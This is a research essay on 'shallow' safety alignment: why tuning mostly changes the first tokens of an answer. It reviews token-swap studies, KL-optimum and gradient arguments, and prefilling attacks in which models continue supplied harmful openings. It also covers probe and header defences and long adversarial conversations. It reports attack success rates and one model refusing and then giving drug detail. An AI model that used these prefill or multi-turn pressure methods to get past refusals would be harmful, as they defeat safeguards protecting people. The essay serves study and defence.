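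Some RL methods also change tokens about which the base model was confident. *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares two RL versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe, changed mostly uncertain predictions. The version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, changed both uncertain and confident ones. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to which tokens RL changes, but how good depends on the training method.

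### Putting base tokens back

The Qwen team measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, it gives the same value whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. On AIME problems, the average divergence was high at the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher at the end. The team links the late rise to how the models format the final answer and end the response.

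The team then swapped tokens both ways, at positions where the divergence exceeded a threshold. In one direction the base model wrote the answer, with tokens from the RL model at those positions. In the other, the RL model wrote it and the base model supplied the tokens. On the 2024 AIME, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, these numbers of changed tokens were enough to gain or lose the benefit of RL:

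| RL method | Main writer | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | RL model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Putting back a few dozen base tokens erased SimpleRL's entire gain, even though the RL model wrote the other 95% of the answer. The inserted tokens were mostly sensible in context. But one bad step can spoil a proof that needs many good ones, so the loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the gain from the opposite swap. A fairer test would check whether inserting equally plausible tokens from a third model does as much damage.

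The swaps ran in order from the start of the answer, so limiting their number shows how much the later ones add. Once the limit was reached, the main model finished alone. The first few swaps already made a measurable difference, and accuracy kept changing smoothly as the limit rose, rather than leveling off after the opening tokens. DAPO, which improved the model more than SimpleRL did, also needed several times as many swaps. If all of its benefit came from a better opening, a handful would have been enough.

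The RL models seldom introduced tokens that were implausible under the base model. Even at high-divergence positions, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top choices, and more than 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three. Most of these would count as unshifted or marginal in Lin's three categories, yet swapping such tokens moved accuracy between 8% and 44%. Two models may therefore behave differently even when only a small share of tokens is shifted.

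*Sparse but Critical* also measured an SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B and found high divergence at many more positions than after RL. Divergence was still greatest near the start, but it remained raised throughout the answer. How quickly the gap fades therefore depends on the training method, so a curve from one method is a poor guide to another.

### Whether the gap returns in long chains

Li and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen (the "leader") with non-reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters each (the "drafts"). In this comparison the gap partly returned, with disagreement rising from about 20% of tokens back to about 30%.

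The base and tuned models disagree most at the beginnings of sentences, where the rate is about 40%, dropping to around 15% within a few tokens. Many of the disagreements involve words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Each new sentence is a chance to continue, check or change course, so this kind of choice recurs throughout a long chain of reasoning, whereas in an ordinary answer it mostly comes up once, at the start.

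The comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training, because the leader is about twenty times larger and is also trained to reason. As a partial check, the researchers compared the leader with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and disagreement stayed low throughout, so size alone doesn't produce the rise. But the small model had learned from similar reasoning data, which could hide an effect of size that appears only between models with different training. Comparing the 32-billion-parameter leader with its own base model would isolate the effect of training.

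The leader also learned to reason through SFT on a larger model's written solutions. The Qwen team's SFT result would lead one to expect a lasting gap. The rise may therefore reflect training on reasoning traces more than reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues used the pattern to design their own swap. The leader model generated the first paragraph and at least the first 15 tokens of each later sentence, and the draft model took over once both models had produced the same five tokens in a row. With an ordinary instruction-tuned draft, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49% to 86%, compared with 94% for the leader alone. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 0% to 20%, far below the leader's 67%.

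The leader wrote 59% of the text on the AIME problems, so this is a much blunter intervention than borrowing 4% of tokens. But it shows that good sentence openings are not enough on hard problems when a weak model finishes the sentences. Under a strong leader, the small draft model did about as well on these problems without instruction tuning as with it.

### Few decisive tokens, small averages

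The "Wait" that led to the overlap check shows how little a decisive token can add to an average. Suppose the RL model gave that word a 90% chance and the base model gave it 5%, with the rest of the probability on one alternative. The divergence at that position would be 2.4 nats, which is larger than most opening tokens produce. If the two models agreed perfectly on the rest of the 2,085-token answer, the average divergence would be about 0.001 nats. The peak would also disappear from the curve once this answer was averaged with others in which the moment for a check came earlier, later or never.

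When the average difference between the base and tuned models is low late in a generation, the models may be interchangeable after the opening, as they nearly were for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, or they may agree almost everywhere but differ at a few tokens that decide the result, as on the AIME problems. Only swapping tokens between the models shows which is true.

Preference tuning may or may not produce decisive late tokens. RL with verifiable rewards scores the final answer, so it rewards a late correction that rescues a solution, and mathematics may be an unusually good place to find such tokens. The equivalent test for preference tuning would swap tokens between a DPO model and its SFT checkpoint, only in the second half of answers several thousand tokens long. It would count late refusals, corrected mistakes and false statements instead of correct mathematical answers.

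## Why training changes the start of an answer most

Preference tuning puts much of its change into the first few words of an answer, even though a well-placed "Wait" late in the working can rescue a solution. Part of the reason is the training objective, and it would hold even if training worked perfectly. RLHF and DPO both maximize reward minus a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence, and that problem has an exact solution.

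### The best model under a KL penalty

For a prompt x and a reference model P_ref, where training starts, the best model gives each answer y the probability

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp( reward(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward and substitute the result into the RLHF objective: a model P's average, over its own answers, of the reward minus β × ln(P/P_ref). The average becomes

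β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(P ‖ P*).

The first term is the same for every P, and the divergence is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the best model. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Working out the effect on a single token takes one more quantity, the soft value of an unfinished answer s:

V(s) = β × ln( average of exp(reward/β) over the ways P_ref would finish s ).

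*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form. The soft value lies between the average reward of those endings and the best reward among them, and moves towards the best as β shrinks. Once the answer is complete, the soft value equals its reward.

Under P*, all the answers that begin with s have a combined probability of P_ref(s) × exp(V(s)/β) / Z. The probability of the next token a is the same expression for the longer prefix, divided by the expression for s. Z cancels, which leaves

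ln( P*(a | s) / P_ref(a | s) ) = ( V(s followed by a) − V(s) ) / β.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version in which any token can receive a reward. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses the equation in reverse, summing a DPO model's log-ratios to estimate how good a partial answer will be once it is finished.

The tuned model should therefore depart from the reference only at tokens that change how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. The formula does not include a token's position.

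### When one token settles the matter

Suppose β is 0.2 and, for a harmful request, a refusal earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. The base model, which is the reference here, has a 0.10 probability of choosing a first token that begins a refusal, and that token determines whether the full response is a refusal.

Since exp(1/0.2) is about 148.4, refusing gets a weight of 0.10 × 148.4 = 14.84 and complying keeps its weight of 0.90. The best refusal probability is 14.84/15.74, or 0.94. The cost is

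KL = 0.943 × ln(0.943/0.10) + 0.057 × ln(0.057/0.90) ≈ 1.96 nats.

The soft value also changes only at the first token, going from 0.55 to 1 if the model refuses or to 0 if it complies. The log-ratio for refusing is (1 − 0.55)/0.2, or about 2.24, which makes a refusal 9.4 times as likely as before training. From the second token on, every log-ratio is zero because the soft value stays constant.

This model's divergence from the base model would be 1.96 nats at the first token and zero afterwards. If someone forced the answer to begin with compliance, the perfectly tuned model would finish it exactly as the base model would. In this example, the best possible result of the training is shallow alignment that changes only the first token.

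But this result depends on the first token fully determining the reward. Suppose instead that, at one later token in an answer that has begun to comply, the base model switches to a refusal with probability 0.02, and that this late refusal also earns a reward of 1. The weights are 0.02 × 148.4 = 2.97 for refusing and 0.98 for continuing to comply, so the best probability of refusing is 0.75. The divergence at that token is 2.39 nats, more than at the first token in the original example.

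So a KL penalty is compatible with large changes deep in an answer. The chance to refuse later also makes the opening less critical. The best probability of refusing at the first token drops to 0.81, though 95% of answers still end in a refusal, whether it comes at the start or later. How large the late change should be depends on the reward for a late refusal. If that reward were only 0.5, because the answer had already given some help, the best probability of refusing late would be 0.20. If it were zero, the probability would stay at 0.02.

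The same goes for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a DPO model can represent any reward function spread over the tokens of an answer, including one that gives most of its reward near the end.

### No gradient after the harm horizon

The path that training takes is a separate question from which model is best. Training adjusts a model's weights along a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to improve the objective and how quickly the objective would improve. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) works out how much of that gradient comes from each token position.

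Young gives every finished answer a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises λ times the expected harm, plus the KL divergence from the base model. This is the same problem as before, with harm as a negative reward and λ = 1/β, so λ = 5 in the example above.

Let h be the expected harm of an unfinished answer, averaged over the ways the model would finish it. In the first example, h starts at 0.90 because the untrained model complies 90% of the time. It then becomes 0 after a refusal or 1 after compliance. The probability-weighted average is 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which equals the starting value. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present one, is called a martingale.

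The harm of a finished answer is then the starting value of h plus the change in h at each token. Young calls the average squared change at a position its harm information. The first token in the example has harm information of 0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.09, and every later token has none.

Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position. Each term is the covariance between h after the token and the gradient of the token's log-probability, averaged over prefixes. Earlier surprises drop out because they are already fixed when the model draws the token, and later ones because they average to zero whichever token it draws.

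In the example, suppose training can adjust only the model's raw score (or logit) for refusing at the first token. The covariance is −0.09, so a small increase in that score lowers expected harm by 0.09 times the increase. At later tokens h is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero.

The harm horizon is the smallest number of opening tokens that fully determine the harm score. On average, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. In any one batch, however, training on a high-scoring refusal raises the probability of all its tokens, including the last, and the effects on late tokens cancel only over many samples.

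Young also covers answers whose harm is only partly settled. The size of the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of the harm information there. When λ is small, divergence tracks harm information in the sense that the divergence training leaves at a position is at most proportional to λ² times the position's harm information.

The approximation is accurate only for small λ. For a free choice between two options, it equals λ²/2 times the harm information. In the example, it gives 1.1 nats at the first token, while the exact value is 1.96. At the late turn, among answers that reach it, the approximation gives 0.25 nats, while the exact value is 2.39. When training weighs harm heavily and the base model rarely turns back, the best late change can be about ten times the approximate value.

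Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised, and proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover. This conclusion holds if the early tokens determine how harmful the response is. If a late refusal can still lower the harm score, the position where it could occur has harm information and receives some gradient.

Real models use the same weights at every position, so adjusting the weights to change the first token will also disturb the probabilities at token 500. Young accounts for this in an appendix and proves that, past the horizon, any such change is uncorrelated with harm. Young then predicts that tuned models will differ from base models at late positions but be no more likely to recover.

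The proof does not establish that prediction. It assumes that harm is constant past the horizon, so harm would be uncorrelated with any change there, including a large rise in the probability of "I cannot". Training a model to refuse at the first token might well make it somewhat more likely to refuse later. Young suggests measuring late divergence and late recovery side by side, which would settle the question.

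### Whether harm really is settled early

For refusals, it is plausible that training changes the start of an answer most. Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that starting a base model's answers with a few words of refusal is enough to make them mostly harmless.

In a compliant answer, the harmful details can come late. An answer about a dangerous chemical might open with its history, which has no practical use, then go on to the materials, and give quantities and temperatures only at the end.

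In a simple example, an answer has ten paragraphs, and each harmful paragraph adds 0.1 to the harm score. The base model makes each paragraph harmful half the time, independently of the others. Expected harm starts at 0.5, the harm information is the same for every paragraph, and the horizon is at the end of the answer. With λ = 5, the best model makes each paragraph safe 62% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is 0.03 nats per paragraph.

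If the first sentence decides whether all ten paragraphs are harmful, expected harm again starts at 0.5, but the best model chooses the safe opening 99% of the time. This takes a divergence of 0.65 nats, all of it in the first sentence. When harm instead builds independently from paragraph to paragraph, the change runs through the whole answer but is small at each point, so it would be easy to miss on a divergence curve. It leaves expected harm at 0.38.

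Most real answers probably fall in between, where the opening determines whether the model helps and later choices determine how much. Young's bound already allows for gradients at those later choices. We still lack a measurement of how harm information is distributed in real answers. A simple way to get one would be to cut harmful answers off after each paragraph, sample many continuations from each cut, and have a judge score them.

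The reward model matters as much as the answers, because training responds to the score and not to the harm itself. Young points out that a reward model may have its own harm horizon. If its score depended mostly on an apology in the first line, training would be shallow even if the true harm grew with every paragraph.

The horizon also applies only to text that the model would normally write, so the opening may not determine the rest of an answer if someone inserts other text partway through. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that inserting a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can make the rest harmful.

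On this account, accuracy seems quite different from refusal, because a false statement can appear in any sentence. A reward that depended on the accuracy of every sentence would give a gradient at every sentence. If training for honesty is shallow, early settlement is a poor explanation for it, unless the reward model fails to detect late errors.

### Tokens the base model already expects

Young's result concerns reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own samples. In SFT and DPO, the model learns from finished texts, and every token can produce a gradient whether or not it affects harm. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a separate reason why the model might learn little from late tokens in those texts.

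The paper defines a base model as autoregressively consistent if, after some position, it gives each next token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. When one probability is close to 1, small changes in the model's raw scores have very little effect on the output of the softmax, the function that turns those scores into probabilities. The paper proves that, for a consistent model, the gradient of the probabilities after that position is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).

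In SFT, the gradient on the raw score of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The size is 0.90 at p = 0.10 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. If "I cannot" is unlikely but "fulfill your request" is nearly certain to follow, almost all the learning happens at "I cannot". DPO adds up the same kind of terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so the same reasoning applies.

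The paper extends this to many updates, as long as late probabilities stay near 1 throughout. It also assumes a learning rate small enough to keep the total movement of the weights below a fixed bound. The conclusion that late predictions stay close to the base model's therefore follows partly from that bound.

The larger problem is that real models are far from near-certainty. The researchers measured the probabilities that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to successive tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. The researchers call this a soft version of their assumption, since many wordings can express the same continuation.

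That is a fair description of the text, but it doesn't fix the mathematical argument. At p = 0.5 the SFT gradient has size 0.5, a little over half its size at p = 0.10, and the proved bound is too loose to be informative. A few hundred late tokens with gradients of that size could easily outweigh ten early ones, although their gradients may point in different directions.

An average of 0.5 may also combine many near-certain tokens with a few open choices. In that case the argument applies to individual tokens, and the model has little to learn at the end of a stock phrase but plenty wherever the text could go several ways. This agrees better with Zhang and colleagues' results in mathematics, where the base model's uncertainty predicted the changes from RL far better than position did.

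### Do gradients fade with position?

Bach and colleagues make the stronger claim that gradients weaken along an answer because of how language models train. They give two reasons. First, late tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient through more complex attention computations. Second, early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that shape early positions receive contributions from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

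The first reason is doubtful for a transformer, the design behind these models. Attention connects each token directly to every earlier one, and token 500 passes through the same number of layers as token 5. The asymmetry in the second reason is real, but the extra contributions train early positions to be useful for predicting later text and don't necessarily change which word comes first.

The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its main evidence is indirect, consisting of the falling divergence between tuned and base Llama models and the counts of tokens that the base model still favours. These "base-favored" tokens are mostly punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and are rarely harmful. Bach's group interprets them as signs that training began to shift the model's general habits but did not finish.

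Even a fully trained model would have some base-favored tokens, though. Probabilities add up to 1, so if tuning raises the probability of "I cannot", it has to lower the probability of other tokens, which then count as base-favored. The group also found that penalising these tokens during generation makes the model much harder to attack. This is good evidence that the remaining difference affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that fading gradients caused that difference.

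### What the training data leave out

In the worked example, the best probability for the late turn was 0.75. A model that learns from its own samples may never get close to that, because it rarely reaches the point where turning back would help.

Suppose training has already raised the first-token refusal rate to 0.94 and has left the late turn at 0.02. Out of 1,000 answers, about 57 begin to comply, and about one of those turns back. Training can reinforce turning back only through that one answer. The average gradient on the late turn is now roughly 80 times smaller than the gradient on the first token was when training began. As the model refuses more often at the first token, it has fewer chances to learn to recover from a bad opening.

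SFT doesn't have this problem, because the example supplies the text. If an example contained two paragraphs of instructions and then a refusal, the model's 2% chance of turning back would produce a gradient of 0.98, close to the maximum. But people writing example responses to harmful requests normally refuse in the first sentence, so ordinary examples almost never contain a late refusal. Researchers who want such examples have to make them by joining a refusal to the start of a harmful answer.

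Preference pairs could in principle fill the gap, if raters compared answers that differed only near the end. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi and colleagues tested how much the later parts of answers contribute. They cut each answer in every pair to its opening, trained reward models on these openings, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Random guessing would score 50%.

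| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Removing half of every answer hardly reduced overall accuracy, and with RLHFlow accuracy rose. But accuracy on some kinds of task changed a lot, in opposite directions. With the Skywork answers cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%. Safety accuracy barely changed, from 82% with full answers to 80% with only the first quarter, as one would expect if a refusal is recognisable from its opening.

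In the SHP dataset, people wrote the answers and chose between them, and accuracy fell by only three points when the reward model trained on the first quarter of each answer. Language models wrote the answers in the other three datasets, and their tendency to continue as they began might make any answer predictable from its start, but that tendency can't explain the SHP result.

DPO gave a similar result. The group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard baseline, adjusting for length. The model won 21.5% of comparisons before training, 24.9% after training on full answers and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. After training on only the first quarter, it won 21.1%, which was no better than before training.

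These experiments show that the end of an answer adds little to what the beginning already reveals about which answer people prefer. They don't show that people prefer an answer because of its beginning. A careful writer tends to be careful throughout, so a reward model trained only on second halves might have done just as well. The group kept only openings and did not test this.

Half an answer is also too long a span to explain the sharpest part of the peak. In a 400-token answer it is 200 tokens, whereas tuned and base models diverge most in the first ten or so. When the group tried much shorter openings with UltraFeedback, average accuracy fell from 88% on full answers to 71% on the first tenth. For truthfulness it fell from 85% to 64%, though the first fifth was still enough for 81%. The data may therefore help explain why training has little effect on the second half of an answer, but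 not why so much of the change occurs in the first line.

The group also tried something close to a token swap for preference tuning. A DPO model wrote the first part of each answer and its SFT checkpoint wrote the rest. At a given total divergence, this scored higher on a reward model than blending the two models' probabilities throughout. Changing the early tokens therefore adds the most reward per unit of divergence, as the soft-value formula would suggest when openings determine much of the outcome. Changing the later tokens may also add reward, but less for the same divergence.

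### Where the signal lies in long answers

Reward arrives once per answer, so its effect on each token is hard to observe. Distillation is easier to study because a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, and researchers can measure the gap between the two models' probabilities at every position.

*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) measured that gap on student-written answers of up to 16,384 tokens. In one of its two pairs, the student started as Qwen3-8B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished model of the same size. This is close to a comparison of base and tuned models, which is scarce at long lengths, although the student had already had 10 to 30 training steps. The divergence was concentrated in the earlier tokens. The researchers guess that the student is worse at planning a solution than at carrying one out.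 *Less is More* (2026) likewise found, in a case study, that early tokens encode the strategy and later ones mostly execute it.

As Fu and colleagues' test with a safety instruction showed, a peak at the start doesn't require any difference in weights. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, used one model as both student and teacher. They compared two next-token distributions at each position of the student's own answer:

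- the student's, given the problem and the answer so far;
- the teacher's, from a frozen copy of the same model, given the problem, a reference solution with an instruction to work the problem out afresh, and the same answer so far.

They measured the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's before any training, so the entire gap comes from the extra text in the teacher's prompt. It isn't a comparison of a tuned model with a base model. Averaged over five Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, the results were:

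| Token position | Average divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0–127 | 0.287 |
| 128–255 | 0.190 |
| 256–511 | 0.126 |
| 512–1,023 | 0.087 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.067 |
| 2,048–4,095 | 0.056 |
| 4,096–6,143 | 0.048 |

Among answers that ran past 4,096 tokens, the divergence for Qwen3-1.7B still fell from 0.299 nats in the first window to 0.041 in the last, so the fall isn't caused by shorter answers dropping out. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, however, the divergence levelled off at about 0.07 from token 512 onwards.

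A likely cause of this curve is that the growing answer gives both copies more shared text to predict from. By token 4,000, the student's answer already follows one approach, so having the reference solution makes less difference to the next word. Fading gradients and a harm horizon cannot explain the curve, because the two copies have identical weights. The growing shared text would also lower the divergence between a tuned model and its base, regardless of any other causes.

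The gap does not measure how much each token matters for the answer. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that a model with extra text in its prompt need not be the best policy for any given reward, so its log-ratios need not equal changes in soft value. In the paper's tests on ten models, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, even a solution to an unrelated problem produced an average divergence of 0.054 nats, half the 0.108 that the right solution produced.

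As with the Llama-3.1-8B curve, most of the total divergence comes after the peak. Multiplying each average in the table by the number of tokens in its window and adding the results gives about 420 nats for a full 6,144-token answer. The first 128 tokens account for about 9% of that total.

Li and colleagues used hard competition problems to test which positions in an answer were worth training on. Training on only the first 256 tokens of each answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 34.0% to 38.1%. The same training lowered OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy from 63.5% to 60.8%, slightly below the 61.3% it reached after training on the last 256 tokens of answers capped at 1,024 tokens.

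## Whether a model stops once a harmful answer is under way

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at abandoning a harmful answer it has already begun. To test the effect of this, testers take a harmful request and an answer that complies with it, cut the answer off partway, and have the tuned model continue as if it had written the opening itself. They record whether the model keeps complying or stops. Repeating the test with longer openings shows how the model's ability to recover changes as more of the harmful answer is already written.

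Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024, using the 330 harmful answers from their divergence measurements. When they supplied no opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers and the tuned Gemma-7B gave them to 2.1% of the requests. Both rates quickly rose above 50% as they supplied longer openings. This rise is expected given the low divergence between tuned and base models along those answers.

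### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to much longer openings. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who borrowed tokens in mathematics.) The harmful answers they used averaged more than 3,500 tokens and came from a GPT model they had trained to comply with harmful requests. They tested nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

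Without the opening of a harmful answer, the models refused almost every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With an opening of 25 tokens, refusals fell below 10% in several of the open models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% with an opening of 100 tokens. With the longest openings, its refusal rate across four sets of requests was between 0% and 15%.

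The open models lose nearly all their refusals within the first sentence or two of a harmful answer, so the refusal rate can fall only slightly further over the next two thousand tokens. Training on examples of recovery delays this loss but doesn't prevent it.

### Reading harm from the hidden states

Chat software marks the start of each assistant message with a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header. The header normally comes just before the first word of an answer, where tuned models have learned to refuse. Zhang and colleagues inserted extra copies of the header partway through answers and examined the model's hidden state there, which is the list of numbers the model computes at each token to predict the next one.

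They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that labels the answer harmful or benign from the hidden state. The data came from 22,000 benign and 11,000 harmful answers, with a header inserted every 25 tokens up to token 500. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples across the model families. Probes that used the last ordinary token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

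Harm also became easier to detect from the hidden states as the answer grew. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states for harmful and benign answers overlapped just after the prompt, then separated at the headers inserted further into the answer. They became more mixed at the last ordinary token. This comparison relies on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences in the full hidden state, but it agrees with the gap in probe accuracy.

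Inserting a header also changes what the model writes. The group's software periodically copies the unfinished answer, adds a header to the copy, and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of requests across the four sets with this check, and at most 1.3% in any set without it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers approximated the header by starting an extra assistant turn, and the refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every depth.

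A header puts the model back at token position zero, where "I cannot help with that" is a normal continuation, which it seldom is mid-sentence. The harmful text is still in the context, so there may be more reason to refuse than there was at first. This fits the idea that training tied refusals to the start of an answer.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

Zhang and colleagues infer that tuned models recognise harm at any depth but do not express that recognition once an answer is under way. Some of their other results support this. When they asked Gemma-2-9B whether its previous response was harmful, it flagged 95% to 99% of the 500-token openings. In a DeepSeek model, headers brought back fewer refusals, but the probe detected nearly every harmful answer. The probe also kept most of its accuracy after further training on harmful answers removed the models' refusals.

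All the harmful examples in the probe's training data came from one GPT model, while the benign ones came from two other collections, so the probe might have learned to spot that model's style. The long openings came from the same model, so the probe's success on them can't rule this out.

A better check comes from a different experiment, in which manipulated prompts led each model to write its own harmful answers. The researchers tested for harm every 25 tokens, using either inserted headers or the probe. These are the average shares of attacks that succeeded, over four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests:

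| Model | No check | Inserted headers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe did not do much worse on text by five other models, as it would have if it had learned only one GPT model's style. In a test with Gemma-2-9B, it also flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, so it wasn't just reacting to sensitive words. The Ministral row is harder to reconcile with the idea that models only lack a chance to refuse. The probe detected harm in nearly every answer, but 60% of the attacks still succeeded even though the model had repeated chances to start again.

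"Recognise" is also a strong word for what a probe measures. The 500-token openings are plainly harmful, and a capable language model can detect this from the text. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, flagged between 91% and 95% of them without seeing the tested model's hidden states. The hidden state at a header is computed from the preceding text only after the researchers insert the header. High accuracy there means that the model can assess the answer when prompted, but leaves open whether it does so while choosing each ordinary word. The weaker probes at ordinary tokens suggest that it often doesn't, or that the result is in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

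*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests the link between recognition and refusal more directly. The researchers strengthened a hidden-state pattern that represents harm while the model processed a supplied opening to its answer. This restored 86% of refusals when the opening was a single word of agreement, but only 6% to 12% when it was a full sentence promising detailed instructions. Strengthening the pattern only at the tokens the model wrote afterwards restored at most 3%.

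Strengthening the model's internal signal of harm can therefore bring refusals back, but an opening that already commits to answering makes this harder. The researchers strengthened the signal by a fixed amount, so a larger increase might have restored refusals after longer openings too. The method was also fragile. In one comparison, restored refusals dropped from 50% to 21% when the model sampled its words instead of always taking the most probable one.

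"Recognition survives while its expression is lost" fairly summarizes the header experiments if "recognition" means information the model can retrieve. It is less convincing as a claim that the model knows at every word that it should stop but cannot.

### What supplied openings leave out

Zhang and colleagues counted a continuation as a refusal if a keyword search found a phrase such as "I cannot" in its next 50 tokens. This method misses a model that finishes the current step and then objects, or one that drifts into vague and useless advice. It can also count a harmful sentence as a refusal if the sentence happens to contain such a phrase. The near-zero refusal rates may therefore overstate the failure, though probably not by much, because some of Claude Sonnet 4's harmful continuations ran past 4,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to judge harmfulness, which doesn't rely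 on fixed phrases but does depend on GPT-4's judgment.

The tested model also didn't write the opening, and it may be able to tell. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that tuned models recognise and react to their own generations. In one test, the model is told there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the start of its response, then has to answer a question and judge whether they did. If models treat their own writing differently from text supplied to them, results from supplied openings may not apply to harmful answers that models begin themselves.

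The error could go in either direction. A model might abandon an answer more readily if it detects that it didn't write the opening. But a GPT model trained to comply with everything probably writes more emphatic openings than the tested model would, and the tested model may be less likely to stop after them.

The tests also provide little evidence of how often ordinary use leads to a harmful opening. Suppose a model begins to comply with 2% of harmful requests. If it turns back from a tenth of those answers, 1.8% of harmful requests still get a harmful answer. Raising recovery to nine-tenths would reduce that to 0.2%. For someone who can supply the opening every time, the same improvement would cut the harmful share from 90% to 10%. Recovery therefore matters most when somebody can control the model's output, as anyone running an open model can. It matters less for a single direct request,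 although Qi and colleagues note that repeated sampling with varied settings can also lead a model away from its usual refusal.

### Refusals that turn into answers

A model can also start with a refusal and produce harmful content later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined how a model trained on harmful cybersecurity material responded to 110 harmful requests. For ten of them, the initial probability of a refusal was between 0.3 and 0.6. In nine of those ten, the model began by refusing and then produced harmful content. This pattern remained common at higher initial probabilities.

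Harmful training had damaged that model, so the result doesn't describe normal assistants. But it does limit the claim that a model that starts by refusing will keep refusing. The opening can sustain a refusal only if the model's later predictions still make continuing it likely, and further training can change those predictions too.

A milder version appears in a current model without such damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that 94.7% of the model's responses to single harmful requests were harmless, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then continue into related practical detail, framed as harm reduction, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have missed the problem. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them actively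 discouraged drug use, so some readers would call them good answers.

### Long conversations under pressure

In a conversation, a model has a new chance to stop with each reply, because each reply starts with a new header. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with a user who kept pressing for either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. One copy of a model played the assistant and another copy played the user. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

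In the shorter conversations, each message branched into two alternatives, and the researchers followed every branch up to the assistant's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times. They then ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The paper counts messages from both sides, so it calls these points depths 11 and 101. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

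| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
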